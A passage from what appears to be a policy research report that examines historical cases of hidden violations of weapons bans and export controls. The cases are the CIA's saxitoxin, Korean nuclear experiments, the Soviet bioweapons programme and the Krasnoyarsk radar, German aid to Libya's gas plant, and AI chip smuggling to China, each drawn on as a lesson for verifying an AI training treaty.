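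Helms also admitted that he was neither a chemist nor a biologist and could not have written a directive covering everything Gordon was talking about. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975), he drew a circle around what he took the president to mean and added that a scientist would probably draw it differently. Such reinterpretations were hard to prevent because the people who understood the substance well enough to interpret the ban were also bound by it. Leaders who sign a limit on AI training would have the same difficulty, since few ministers could tell post-training from evaluation or maintenance.

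### Who had ordered what

Three CIA officials gave the senators different accounts of the breakdown. William Colby, the director in 1975, said that "a middle-grade officer made a decision which was wrong". Helms, the director in 1970, said he had given clear orders and somebody had disobeyed them. He called it one of the few such instances in his 25 years at the agency. Gordon swore that no order to search out and destroy the CIA's own stocks had reached him. He said he would have been "a darned fool" not to search the storeroom if one had.

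Helms, Karamessines and Gordon could all have been telling the truth as they knew it. Helms agreed with Karamessines to end the programme, and Karamessines passed the instruction to Gottlieb. Karamessines testified that it covered anything the CIA itself held as well as the stock at Fort Detrick, and that Gottlieb later reported carrying it out. If Gottlieb told Gordon only about Fort Detrick, Gordon never heard Helms's full order. Gottlieb could have cleared this up, but he did not testify at the public hearings. Documents could not settle it either, because the instructions were all oral. Mondale complained that after an exhaustive study neither the committee nor the agency could find any written order to look for the toxins or destroy them.

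Colby and Gordon also disagreed about the order of events, which is harder to explain away. Colby said, after his staff had interviewed Gordon, that the toxin reached the CIA first. Gordon's chief then told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the agency's material, and Gordon passed this on but left out the saxitoxin, which he already had. Gordon testified that he closed the project first and that the Army's offer came afterwards. Colby's account suggests that Gordon concealed the toxin, while Gordon's suggests that he accepted an offer he should have refused. Investigators found two inventory sheets with the toxin dated 18 February, a day or two before Gordon thought he had gone to Fort Detrick. But the Army was listing its toxins that week anyway, so the sheets do not prove that the cans had already left.

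The senators suspected that compartmentation was partly to blame. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick project, and they wrote little down. Helms disagreed, telling Senator Charles Mathias, "Maybe human communication was at fault, but not compartmentation." He was right about the order itself, which had to reach only Gottlieb's division, where people had the necessary clearance. But secrecy made it much harder for anyone to check what the division had done, and it left nobody outside the agency in a position to ask what had become of the weapons. Fort Detrick's inventory did not list the stockpile. Helms did not recall telling the White House study group, Kissinger or Nixon that the CIA had such weapons, and he said that the agency would not normally have revealed a secret activity to such a group.

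Nobody inside the agency asked either. Helms never had anyone search for leftover toxin, partly because he believed all of it was at Fort Detrick. Karamessines knew the Technical Services Division might have a small amount but accepted Gottlieb's word. Gordon, who was responsible for the storeroom, never inventoried it and assumed his project officer knew what was there. When Church asked Helms who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms said he had read about it in the newspapers.

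Helms defended spoken orders in general, arguing that a secret organisation would come to a halt if it had to write everything down, but he admitted that a written directive would have been better in this case. The policy did not need to be kept secret, because Nixon had announced it publicly. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the talks on biological weapons, told the committee that an unclassified written order should have gone to the people who handled the material. He said each official should then have certified that, as far as he knew, his office and any others he had direct knowledge of complied. He had heard that the Army did something similar for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A certificate would have forced Gordon either to sign a false statement or to ask a superior whether saxitoxin counted, though it would not have stopped somebody determined to lie.

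The case falls between two grades of approval. Nixon had forbidden the stockpile and, as far as anyone can tell, meant it, although Church acknowledged that his committee had assumed he did. The CIA's leaders did not know the toxin was there. If Gordon is right that the prohibition never reached him as an order, a leader can forbid something publicly and an employee can still believe, or claim to believe, that nobody has forbidden him to do it.

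### Discovery, and what the United States had breached

The CIA found the toxin because Colby repeatedly told his staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable. A similar effort in 1973 had missed it. In late April 1975 an officer not directly involved in the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. Officials looked for records, found few, and began to wonder whether the stockpile had really been destroyed. On 20 May they searched a storeroom about eight feet by ten, which also held cough syrup and batteries, and found the saxitoxin and eight milligrams of cobra venom. The agency immediately informed the White House and the chairmen of its oversight committees.

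Church opened the hearings by saying that the CIA had held the poison for five years after the United States "had entered into a solemn international commitment" against it. He had the dates wrong. In February 1970 the United States had only a presidential order against it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, did not open for signature until April 1972 and entered into force in late March 1975. For nearly all of the five years, therefore, the branch was violating American policy but not a treaty in force.

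Even after March 1975, the legal position is less clear than the senators assumed. Article I of the convention forbids a state to retain toxins in quantities it cannot justify for peaceful purposes, and Colby admitted that eleven grams was excessive for research. But Article II gives each state time to destroy what it has or divert it to peaceful use, "as soon as possible but not later than nine months" after entry into force. That period ran until late December 1975, and officials opened the freezer about eight weeks into it.

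The United States could therefore still comply. The committee voted to let the CIA dispose of the toxin and proposed giving it to research laboratories if the treaty allowed. Leonard thought it did, as long as each laboratory received no more than it needed and the purpose was honest. If the officer had kept quiet in April, the deadline would probably have passed with the toxin still in the freezer, and the United States, one of the treaty's main sponsors, would have been in breach without any senior official knowing.

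Leonard did not expect the affair to deter other governments from signing arms control agreements with the United States, since it was plainly not a deliberate evasion at the highest level. He did expect them to be less willing to take American assurances on trust. The US government had found and published this violation itself, so his fairly mild forecast is little guide to how other governments would have reacted if the Soviet Union had found the toxin first.

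### Uranium and plutonium in South Korea

In the South Korean case, a treaty was in force throughout. The country has had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1975. Under safeguards, the IAEA uses accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the state must report even tiny amounts of such material.

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium in early 2000. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report by the IAEA's director general to its governing board, describes how they vaporised uranium metal and used finely tuned lasers to separate out uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per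 cent uranium-235, and obtained about 200 milligrams of product with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent.

The 77 per cent figure alarmed people because bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent. But the 200 milligrams at 10.2 per cent contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's yardstick for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, over a million times as much. The experiment was valuable for what it taught the scientists about the method.

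South Korea said that about fourteen scientists took part and that only the president of KAERI had authorized the work. It also said the work was part of a wider project on separating isotopes of non-nuclear materials such as gadolinium. The IAEA concluded that the institute had carried out at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. The uranium for the enrichment runs came from a stock of about 154 kilograms of metal that South Korean laboratories had made in the 1980s, also without reporting it.

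An older experiment was hidden more carefully. In 1981 scientists at KAERI's site in Seoul irradiated a small fuel assembly, containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, for 82 days in a research reactor. This turned a little of the uranium into plutonium. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the assembly and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea estimates that the solution contained less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. But the inventory South Korea gave the IAEA for 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still in the reactor core. In September 1983 South Korea wrote the assembly off as discarded and never irradiated, although it had earlier reported the irradiation.

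In 1997 IAEA inspectors took samples from the shielded cells beside the reactor and found two particles of irradiated uranium with traces of plutonium. The sampling technique was new, and the agency treated the result cautiously. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea admitted nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and on 31 March 2004 South Korea acknowledged the experiment. It said that the scientists had acted only out of scientific interest, and that no operating records or technical reports remained.

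### Did the government know?

South Korea said that all of these experiments took place without the government's knowledge or authorization, and that it discovered the laser enrichment only in June 2004. Several facts make this hard to accept in full. South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in during March 2004 but would not allow them to take samples until it had submitted a new declaration. It kept saying until that August that the laser programme had used no nuclear material.

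The refusals are weak evidence that the ministry knew about the uranium. The IAEA had asked for the visits as a "transparency measure", and the government could lawfully decline them until February 2004, when the Additional Protocol it had signed in 1999 took effect and gave inspectors wider access. A ministry that knew about the uranium would have had good reason to refuse. But a ministry that knew nothing might also have refused, either on the advice of an institute with something to hide or to protect laser technology from foreign eyes. The IAEA's report does not identify the officials who refused or describe what KAERI had told them, so the refusals don't show which explanation is right.

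The accounting for the plutonium experiment is more damaging. The false entries went to the IAEA in the state's name. Whoever compiled them may only have copied what KAERI supplied, and officials in office in 2004 could easily have been unaware of an experiment done 22 years earlier. But from December 1999 the government had a specific reason to investigate, because the IAEA was asking about plutonium at a named site. The government took more than four years to give an explanation. It is at least as plausible that it deliberately avoided finding out during that time as that it simply did not know. The claim of ignorance about the laser work in early 2000 is believable, because that work was brief, small and part of a lawful project.

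The South Korean government reported the enrichment itself, in connection with the first declaration required by the new protocol, which counts in its favour. It then let inspectors interview scientists, take samples and seal equipment. But its disclosure was incomplete. The IAEA learned of some of the uranium metal production only through its own inspections, and of an attempt at chemical enrichment from 1979 to 1981 only after asking about information in open sources.

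The director general called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. The 35-member Board of Governors considered the case on 26 November 2004. Its chairman said that the Board shared the concern and welcomed South Korea's corrective steps and cooperation. The Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, which would have required a report to the UN Security Council.

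The Board could take this course without deciding who had known what. The IAEA had described each lapse as a failure by the Republic of Korea, with no separate category for scientists acting alone. The state was responsible for the missing reports, and the Board softened its response because the amounts were small and the government was by then cooperating. This approach gave other governments a reason to confess, but it also permanently left open what officials had known.

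### What the two cases have in common

| | CIA saxitoxin | Korean plutonium | Korean laser enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1970 | 1982 | 2000 |
| Highest official known to have approved | Branch chief | None named | President of KAERI |
| Amount | 11.4 grams | Under 40 milligrams in solution | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium |
| Gap in the records | Missing from Fort Detrick's inventory; nobody inventoried the storeroom | False entries in reports to the IAEA | Uranium metal and product never reported |
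| First sign | Staff member's tip, after 5 years | Particles in samples, after 15 years | Government's declaration, after 4 years |

In both cases the people closest to the material kept quiet, and their superiors relied on records that those people controlled. This allowed the South Korean laboratory to falsify its accounts, which the CIA unit didn't need to do because it had no account of the toxin. The CIA's leaders might have found the toxin in an afternoon by listing what was on the shelves and in the freezer.

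Gordon's testimony clearly shows an attachment to past investment, but for KAERI this is only an inference. Its scientists already had lasers that worked on other metals and uranium left over from the 1980s, so trying the lasers on uranium required few additional resources. An AI treaty that required developers to delete a trained model would create a temptation more like Gordon's. The model might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, its makers could think of good uses for it, and a copy would take up less space than Gordon's two cans.

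Reinterpretation of the rule is also well documented only at the CIA. The IAEA's report does not describe how the Korean scientists understood their duty to report. They may have regarded uranium as just another metal in an isotope project, or they may have known they were breaking the rules. Both units also did lawful work similar to the forbidden work, defensive research at the CIA and work on non-nuclear isotopes at the Korean laboratory, and this made the forbidden work look ordinary. AI developers would always be in that position, because permitted and prohibited training use the same chips and much the same code.

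Two cases are too few to show how often small units secretly keep what has been banned. Both are known because a government eventually disclosed them, so the evidence leaves out any units that kept their secret or whose governments kept it for them. Neither unit stood to make money, so the cases are also weak evidence of how a company with investors and competitors would behave.

The small scale limits the comparison further. Three people could hide eleven grams of poison because it needed no budget, building or staff. A team that secretly trains an existing model on sixteen chips would be in a similar position, but a run on thousands of chips would need a great deal of electricity, and somebody senior would normally have to approve it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, is a better case for examining whether a violation can grow to industrial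 size while political leaders remain misinformed.

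## A weapons establishment that misled its own leaders: the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet biological weapons programme had between 40 and 50 facilities, a test island in the Aral Sea, and seven or eight standby plants that could together have produced thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. The country's leaders had approved the programme, so it did not begin as an unsanctioned violation. Later leaders had less control over it when they tried to end parts of it and then, at least officially, all of it.

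### A violation ordered at the top

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decisive step to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the programme violated the convention once it took effect in March 1975. This violation counts as "ordered" on the scale of approval.

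Some of the pressure for the expansion came from scientists. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West, decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into their institutes. A few senior scientists told the Central Committee that the new techniques might yield weapons that older methods of breeding microbes could not. The Defence Ministry was not especially keen. The scientists had proposed the violation themselves, and they had careers and laboratories to lose if later leaders ended the program.

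The leadership also built a system of secrecy that later worked against its successors. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency that made medicines and vaccines. Most staff were told that their institute did civilian research, and a smaller group that it was preparing defences against enemy germs. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. This secrecy hid the programme from foreign spies, but it also left a Soviet leader with very few people to ask about it, nearly all of whom wanted the work to continue.

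### Destroying the stockpile but not the programme

By November 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's Politburo was discussing the programme under the heading "Special Problems". Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet plants. The Politburo set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the germ stockpiles and the machines that filled weapons with them. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly requested and received extensions, which moved the deadline into 1990. Destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, according to Leitenberg.

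The Politburo had not asked for compliance with the convention, so this is a less clear case of a military establishment defying civilian leaders than it appears. The Politburo planned to dispose of the items that inspectors would most easily recognize and keep the rest of the programme. The officers who won extensions were therefore delaying a partial clean-up that would still have left the country in breach. The leaders could also have refused the extensions. The delays are decent evidence that the establishment could continue past a deadline, but weaker evidence that Gorbachev's Politburo wanted to end the programme.

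Meanwhile, the establishment kept promoting its weapons. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011) reproduces notes from a July 1989 meeting of a Politburo commission, where Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb. He put their relative cost at $1, compared with $800 for nuclear weapons and $2,000 for conventional ones.

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and began describing the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, to trace the argument this caused in Moscow. Western governments had long suspected that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a military laboratory just upwind, while Soviet officials blamed causes such as tainted meat. On 5 January 1990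 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected in writing that there had been no accident at the laboratory and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information, which he had disclosed to the fifteen people on the circulation list for a secret draft resolution.

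### The decree with an extra paragraph

Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's second-in-command, also wanted a change of course, but to protect the weapons program rather than to comply with the treaty. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he reasoned that foreign inspectors would eventually see the production lines and force the Soviet Union to abandon everything. If the agency gave up much of its production first, it might save its research, and as long as it kept its strains in its vaults, it would be only three or four months from full capacity. A KGB officer told him that the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had already sent Gorbachev a memo recommending an end to the production lines.

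In the spring of 1990 Alibek and a colleague drafted a four-paragraph decree for Gorbachev to sign. The first paragraph ended Biopreparat's role as an offensive warfare agency, and the last separated it from the Ministry of Medical Industry. Kalinin had wanted that separation for his own reasons, which may explain why he agreed to take the draft to the Kremlin.

On 5 May Kalinin showed Alibek the approved decree. It contained all of Alibek's paragraphs, but somebody had added one instructing Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready "for further manufacture and development". Alibek suspected Vladimir Davydov, a colonel at headquarters, who did not answer when Alibek asked whether he had added it. Kalinin said Alibek was taking it too seriously, since with this paper "everyone gets to do what he wants to do".

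Alibek does not say who wrote the addition. Kalinin had been handling the draft and is an obvious suspect, but an official in the Kremlin could also have wanted it. It is also unclear whether Gorbachev saw the paragraph before he approved the decree. If he did, nobody deceived him, and he authorized an order that closed the programme but kept it ready to reopen.

Kalinin's prediction proved accurate. Alibek used the decree's opening paragraph as authority to order the destruction of a test chamber at Stepnogorsk, an anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's director asked Alibek whether he had been drinking, and work began only after Alibek threatened to fire him. Davydov, meanwhile, authorized new railcars for mobile production plants. Vector converted some of its largest buildings to civilian use but went ahead with a new one for growing dangerous viruses. Headquarters never sent the decree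 to the institute directors, who had heard of it but could not act without an order.

Alibek is a single witness, writing nine years later, and some of his other claims are doubtful. He writes that Soviet scientists had adapted intercontinental missiles to carry germs by the 1970s, but Leitenberg reports no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. His account of the decree is more believable, because the Politburo's 1986 plan also removed the weapons but kept the means of making them. If a government ordered an AI laboratory to end a banned project but let it keep its chips, code and trained models, the laboratory could similarly restart the project.

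### What Zaikov told Gorbachev

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large secret programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a letter about the programme that Gorbachev had requested. Hoffman calls the letter's account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world and to one another, including the president.

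Zaikov acknowledged that a programme existed, writing that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had developed twelve recipes for biological weapons and the means to use them. After reading this, Gorbachev must have known that the ambassadors' claims were at least partly true, although he may have thought the programme was smaller or closer to its end than it was.

Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same. This was false, but American agencies had once encouraged the Soviet Union to believe it. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its program. Leitenberg says that other parts of the US government did not know about the operation, and that it stopped in mid-1971, after the National Security Council and the CIA learned of it. The operation does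 not appear in the available Central Committee papers, so we cannot tell from them whether it influenced Soviet policy. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists that it had no effect on the decision to violate the convention.

By 1990 the Soviet side had little evidence that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. Alibek recalls asking two generals, one from the KGB and one from military intelligence, for the locations of current American weapons facilities. A few weeks later they named sites that he already knew were inactive. But the allegation remained useful to people defending the Soviet programme, because it let them present a violation as a precaution. An AI developer that wanted to exceed a treaty limit could make a similar claim about its foreign rivals, and its government might find the claim hard to check.

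Soviet leaders went on denying the programme to foreign governments. When Margaret Thatcher raised it in June 1990, Gorbachev replied that there were apparently facilities working in the field, "but not quite in this direction". In March 1991 he asked James Baker, the US secretary of state, whether it might all be fantasy. Officials in Zaikov's office drafted talking points for Shevardnadze's meeting with Baker on 1 August 1990. They included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and added that the government was considering a law to make individuals criminally liable for breaches of the convention, which would have covered the people who ran Biopreparat.

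The talking points also included an offer of visits to any facility the Americans had named. But when the Foreign Ministry told the weapons establishment that October about an agreement on visits, it let the establishment choose the sites. The general who ran the military side refused to let foreigners into any of his laboratories. Biopreparat offered four institutes, including Pasechnik's old one in Leningrad, where staff had already removed the evidence of weapons research. According to Hoffman, the British and American experts who came in January 1991 went home more suspicious than before.

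### How much Gorbachev knew

Gorbachev gave up thousands of nuclear missiles and tanks over his generals' objections, yet he did not stop this programme. One possible explanation is that the military deceived him. Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a 2009 talk by Hoffman, reports that Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the programme down but never did. The Zaikov letter supports this explanation, though the aide had an obvious interest in protecting Gorbachev's reputation.

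The other reading is that Gorbachev knew enough and found it convenient not to press for more. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents establish with "absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal offensive programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with him or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, which gave him ample reason to question what his officials had said. A full admission would have damaged his standing abroad. It would also have set him against the military just when he was turning to hardliners for support, as the Warsaw Pact dissolved, food ran short and the Baltic republics demanded independence.

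Both readings can be partly right, and Leitenberg accepts much of each, since he also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Gorbachev may have believed false assurances about the size of the programme or the progress of its closure, but he was responsible for his own denials that it existed. From mid-May 1990 at the latest, the violation counts as "tolerated", and the denials to foreign leaders protected the people responsible. Any deception made toleration easier, because a leader with a reassuring letter on file can delay asking for an independent check.

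Gorbachev's motives are much harder to establish, and Hoffman still called the matter a puzzle after years of studying the documents. He lists nine possible explanations, including that the programme's managers were too strong to confront, that nuclear arms mattered more to Gorbachev, and that Gorbachev wanted something in reserve against the American missile defence plan.

*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history of the subject, concludes that Gorbachev tried to end the programme but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded. Its sources are uneven. Zilinskas warns that the official Soviet records are still secret, and that the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny its existence or its offensive purpose. Most of the witnesses come from Biopreparat and lacked the clearance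 to know about decisions at the top. Katayev's papers partly fill the gap. They are strong evidence of what senior officials wrote to each other in 1989 and 1990, but they can't show what Gorbachev believed when he read what they wrote.

### Yeltsin's decree

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, at first seemed more willing to act. Under American pressure he admitted publicly in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed, and on 11 April he issued a decree ending it. He also promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the officers who had run it.

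According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin did not dismiss the men he had promised to fire, and the officers who had advised him in January to continue the biological weapons programme kept their posts. In February he had chosen Anatoly Kuntsevich, one of the men he later promised to fire, to head a new commission on the matter. If Feaver is right that officers obey when they expect civilians to punish disobedience, these officers had little reason to obey.

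On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary and the US secretary of state wrote privately to Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, about their continuing concerns. The Spectator (1993), which obtained the letter, reported evidence that Biopreparat was not fully under the government's control. More defectors had come forward by then, and Britain and the United States maintained that the programme was still running in September. That month they pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which promised them access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities.

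The agreement also let Russia visit Western sites in return, and Russian negotiators used this to stall. They demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and insisted on settling definitions and ground rules before any foreigner entered a Defence Ministry laboratory. When the Foreign Ministry's negotiators agreed to something, officials from the military and the arms industry got it reversed. The talks ended in 1996 without access to the three main military laboratories, which were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote twenty years later.

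Western governments did better at the civilian institutes and the Agriculture Ministry's plants, where they offered money to convert to peaceful work. These programmes gave foreigners enough access to satisfy themselves that the sites were doing legitimate research and business. This fits the managerial school's view that assistance helps where a government or its staff want to comply. The Defence Ministry did not want to comply, and no president forced it to.

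Historians disagree about Yeltsin much as they do about Gorbachev. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of Hoffman's book, says that Yeltsin tried to shut the programme down but his own generals subverted him. Leitenberg is less forgiving and thinks Yeltsin assumed a decree would be enough, then lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

Yeltsin's failure to dismiss the officers supports Leitenberg's view. He could have removed a general with little more than a signature, whereas he needed experts and inspectors to check whether a laboratory had stopped its weapons work. He may have feared what the military would do in return, in which case this was closer to involuntary defection. But he can't have kept believing that his decree had settled the matter, because foreign governments kept telling him that it hadn't. Leitenberg says it is still unknown whether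 the programme ever closed. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty much more visibly. The treaty allowed each side to build missile early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help direct a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983, an American satellite spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. American analysts thought the project must have been planned at least five years before work began, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

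Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, on who chose the radar's site. After much internal debate, they say, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff decisively tipped the balance in favour of Krasnoyarsk. A lawful site such as Noril'sk, in the far north, would have cost far more because it had brutal weather and no infrastructure. If anyone objected to Krasnoyarsk, officials could say that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

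The defence minister backed the choice, so this violation was also "ordered" and not a local engineer's mistake, even if the main reason was to save money. The choice was not part of a plan to defend the whole country against missiles, but outsiders had trouble believing that the explanation was so dull. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war, but Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that it was clearly an early-warning radar and would have been no use for directing a missile defence.

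Gorbachev and Shevardnadze inherited the problem in 1985. In December 1986 Katayev wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Soviet diplomats still kept claiming that it was for space tracking. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that it would be very useful for that purpose. Soviet representatives later conceded the point in the treaty's consultative commission.

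In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had put the radar there for convenience and to save money, and would dismantle it. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that a month later he told the Soviet parliament the radar was an open violation of the treaty. He said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station". Officials may have kept the truth from the new leaders, or the leaders may have known it and taken four years to overcome resistance. Katayev's note shows that at least some of the Central Committee's staff had the facts within two years, so ignorance cannot explain all the delay.

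The Soviet Union dismantled the radar while the germ programme survived, partly because the radar was much easier to investigate. Satellites could show where it stood and which way it faced, so the Soviet military could not deny its existence to Gorbachev. The germ programme's fermenters could also make vaccines, and Western governments depended on defectors to learn what was in them. The United States also made the radar a public issue. Gorbachev badly wanted a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States told the Soviet Union that the Senate was unlikely to approve one while the radar stood. Britain and the United States raised the germ programme with him mostly in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him further.

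## Companies that evade controls, from chemical plants to AI chips

The Soviet officers, the CIA chemists and the Korean scientists were protecting their own work, and few of them stood to make money from it. Companies that break trade limits usually do it for profit. Criminal court records describe their methods in two cases that are especially useful for thinking about an AI treaty. In the 1980s, the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a poison gas plant. The second case, which is still going on, is the smuggling into China of AI chips subject to American export controls.

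### How firms get round trade controls

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Officials rarely see the goods arrive, so they rely on papers that name the buyer, the intended use and the destination. A company that evades the controls falsifies at least one of these details.

Companies hide the buyer by selling through an intermediary, often a front with no real business. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an alleged example in Tampa, Florida. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal but bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. Investigators tend to find such companies through purchases that don't fit their stated business, or through their bank accounts. In the Tampa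 case, prosecutors cite more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

A false statement of end use may name the real buyer but misstate what the buyer will do with the goods. Visiting the site can expose this, but it works less well if the lawful and unlawful uses look alike, as with a plant that could make either insecticide or nerve gas, or if the buyer has time to prepare. Sometimes the order itself is suspicious. In the largest AI chip case, prosecutors say the supposed end user had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it was buying.

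Companies also ship through third countries because the rules depend on the destination. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which chips left the United States with papers listing Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries required no licence at the time, so customs officers at the American port had little reason to object. Somebody usually discovers this kind of diversion later, by comparing what a company imported with what it still has.

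Bloomberg journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reproduces these figures in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

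### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

In 1984 Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of Imhausen-Chemie, accepted a $150 million contract for a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, supposedly to make pharmaceuticals and insecticides. Time magazine reported that he admitted at his trial to realizing soon afterwards that it was for nerve gas. He went ahead anyway and set up a dummy company in Hong Kong. His firm sent components to Hong Kong and from there to Libya, and he made a profit of $12 million.

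Several people inside the firm knew, including its chief chemist, Eugen Lang, who told a court that he had known since 1986 that the work was illegal. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, he took out a cheque for 225,000 marks (about $130,000) in the courtroom, said it was his bonus from the project, and gave it away.

NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* cites reports that companies from a dozen nations helped to build Rabta. Some of these suppliers may have believed the cover story. Another German company, Salzgitter Industriebau, supplied plans. The West German state owned its parent company, but that did not ensure that the government knew what the plans were for.

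The West German government had received warnings. In March 1989 Jesse Helms, a Republican senator, described the government's own report to its parliament. According to his account, *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms 1989), the foreign intelligence service reported in April 1980 that West German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant. From that month on, the service sent 24 reports on Libyan chemical weapons activity. Helms concluded that the government "knew a lot and they knew it early".

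That conclusion is fair about Libya's intentions but less so about Imhausen. The 1980 report came four years before the firm's contract, so it must have referred to other people. A report about unnamed "experts" is also too vague to support a criminal charge. But it gave officials a reason, well before 1984, to look closely at chemical equipment bound for Libya and at German companies with unexplained business there. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation only in January 1989, when American newspapers had already published the accusation and the plant was largely complete.

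West Germany had no suitable offence for helping a foreign country make chemical weapons, so prosecutors had to charge Hippenstiel-Imhausen with export and tax offences. A Mannheim court sentenced him to five years in prison in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports that in 1991 Lang received 16 months and a fine of more than $100,000, an engineer 14 months, and another designer a suspended sentence. Twelve other cases were pending, and Lang also faced a charge of misrepresenting the project to obtain government research money.

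In November 1990 parliament made it a crime for Germans to help develop or produce chemical weapons, even abroad. In 1992 the government set up a separate federal export office, and parliament gave customs investigators powers to intercept mail and telephone calls before an illegal export took place. These changes made it easier to stop a company early and to charge it with what it had actually done.

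They did not end the trade. Other German businessmen supplied Libya with equipment for chemical weapons during the 1990s, when the country was under an arms embargo. Courts jailed two of them in 1997. A third, Berge Balanian, took refuge in Lebanon and returned in 2006. According to DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008), he received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of €20,000. The convictions show that some people still thought the risk worth taking, though we can't infer from them how many companies the new law deterred.

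### How many AI chips reach China

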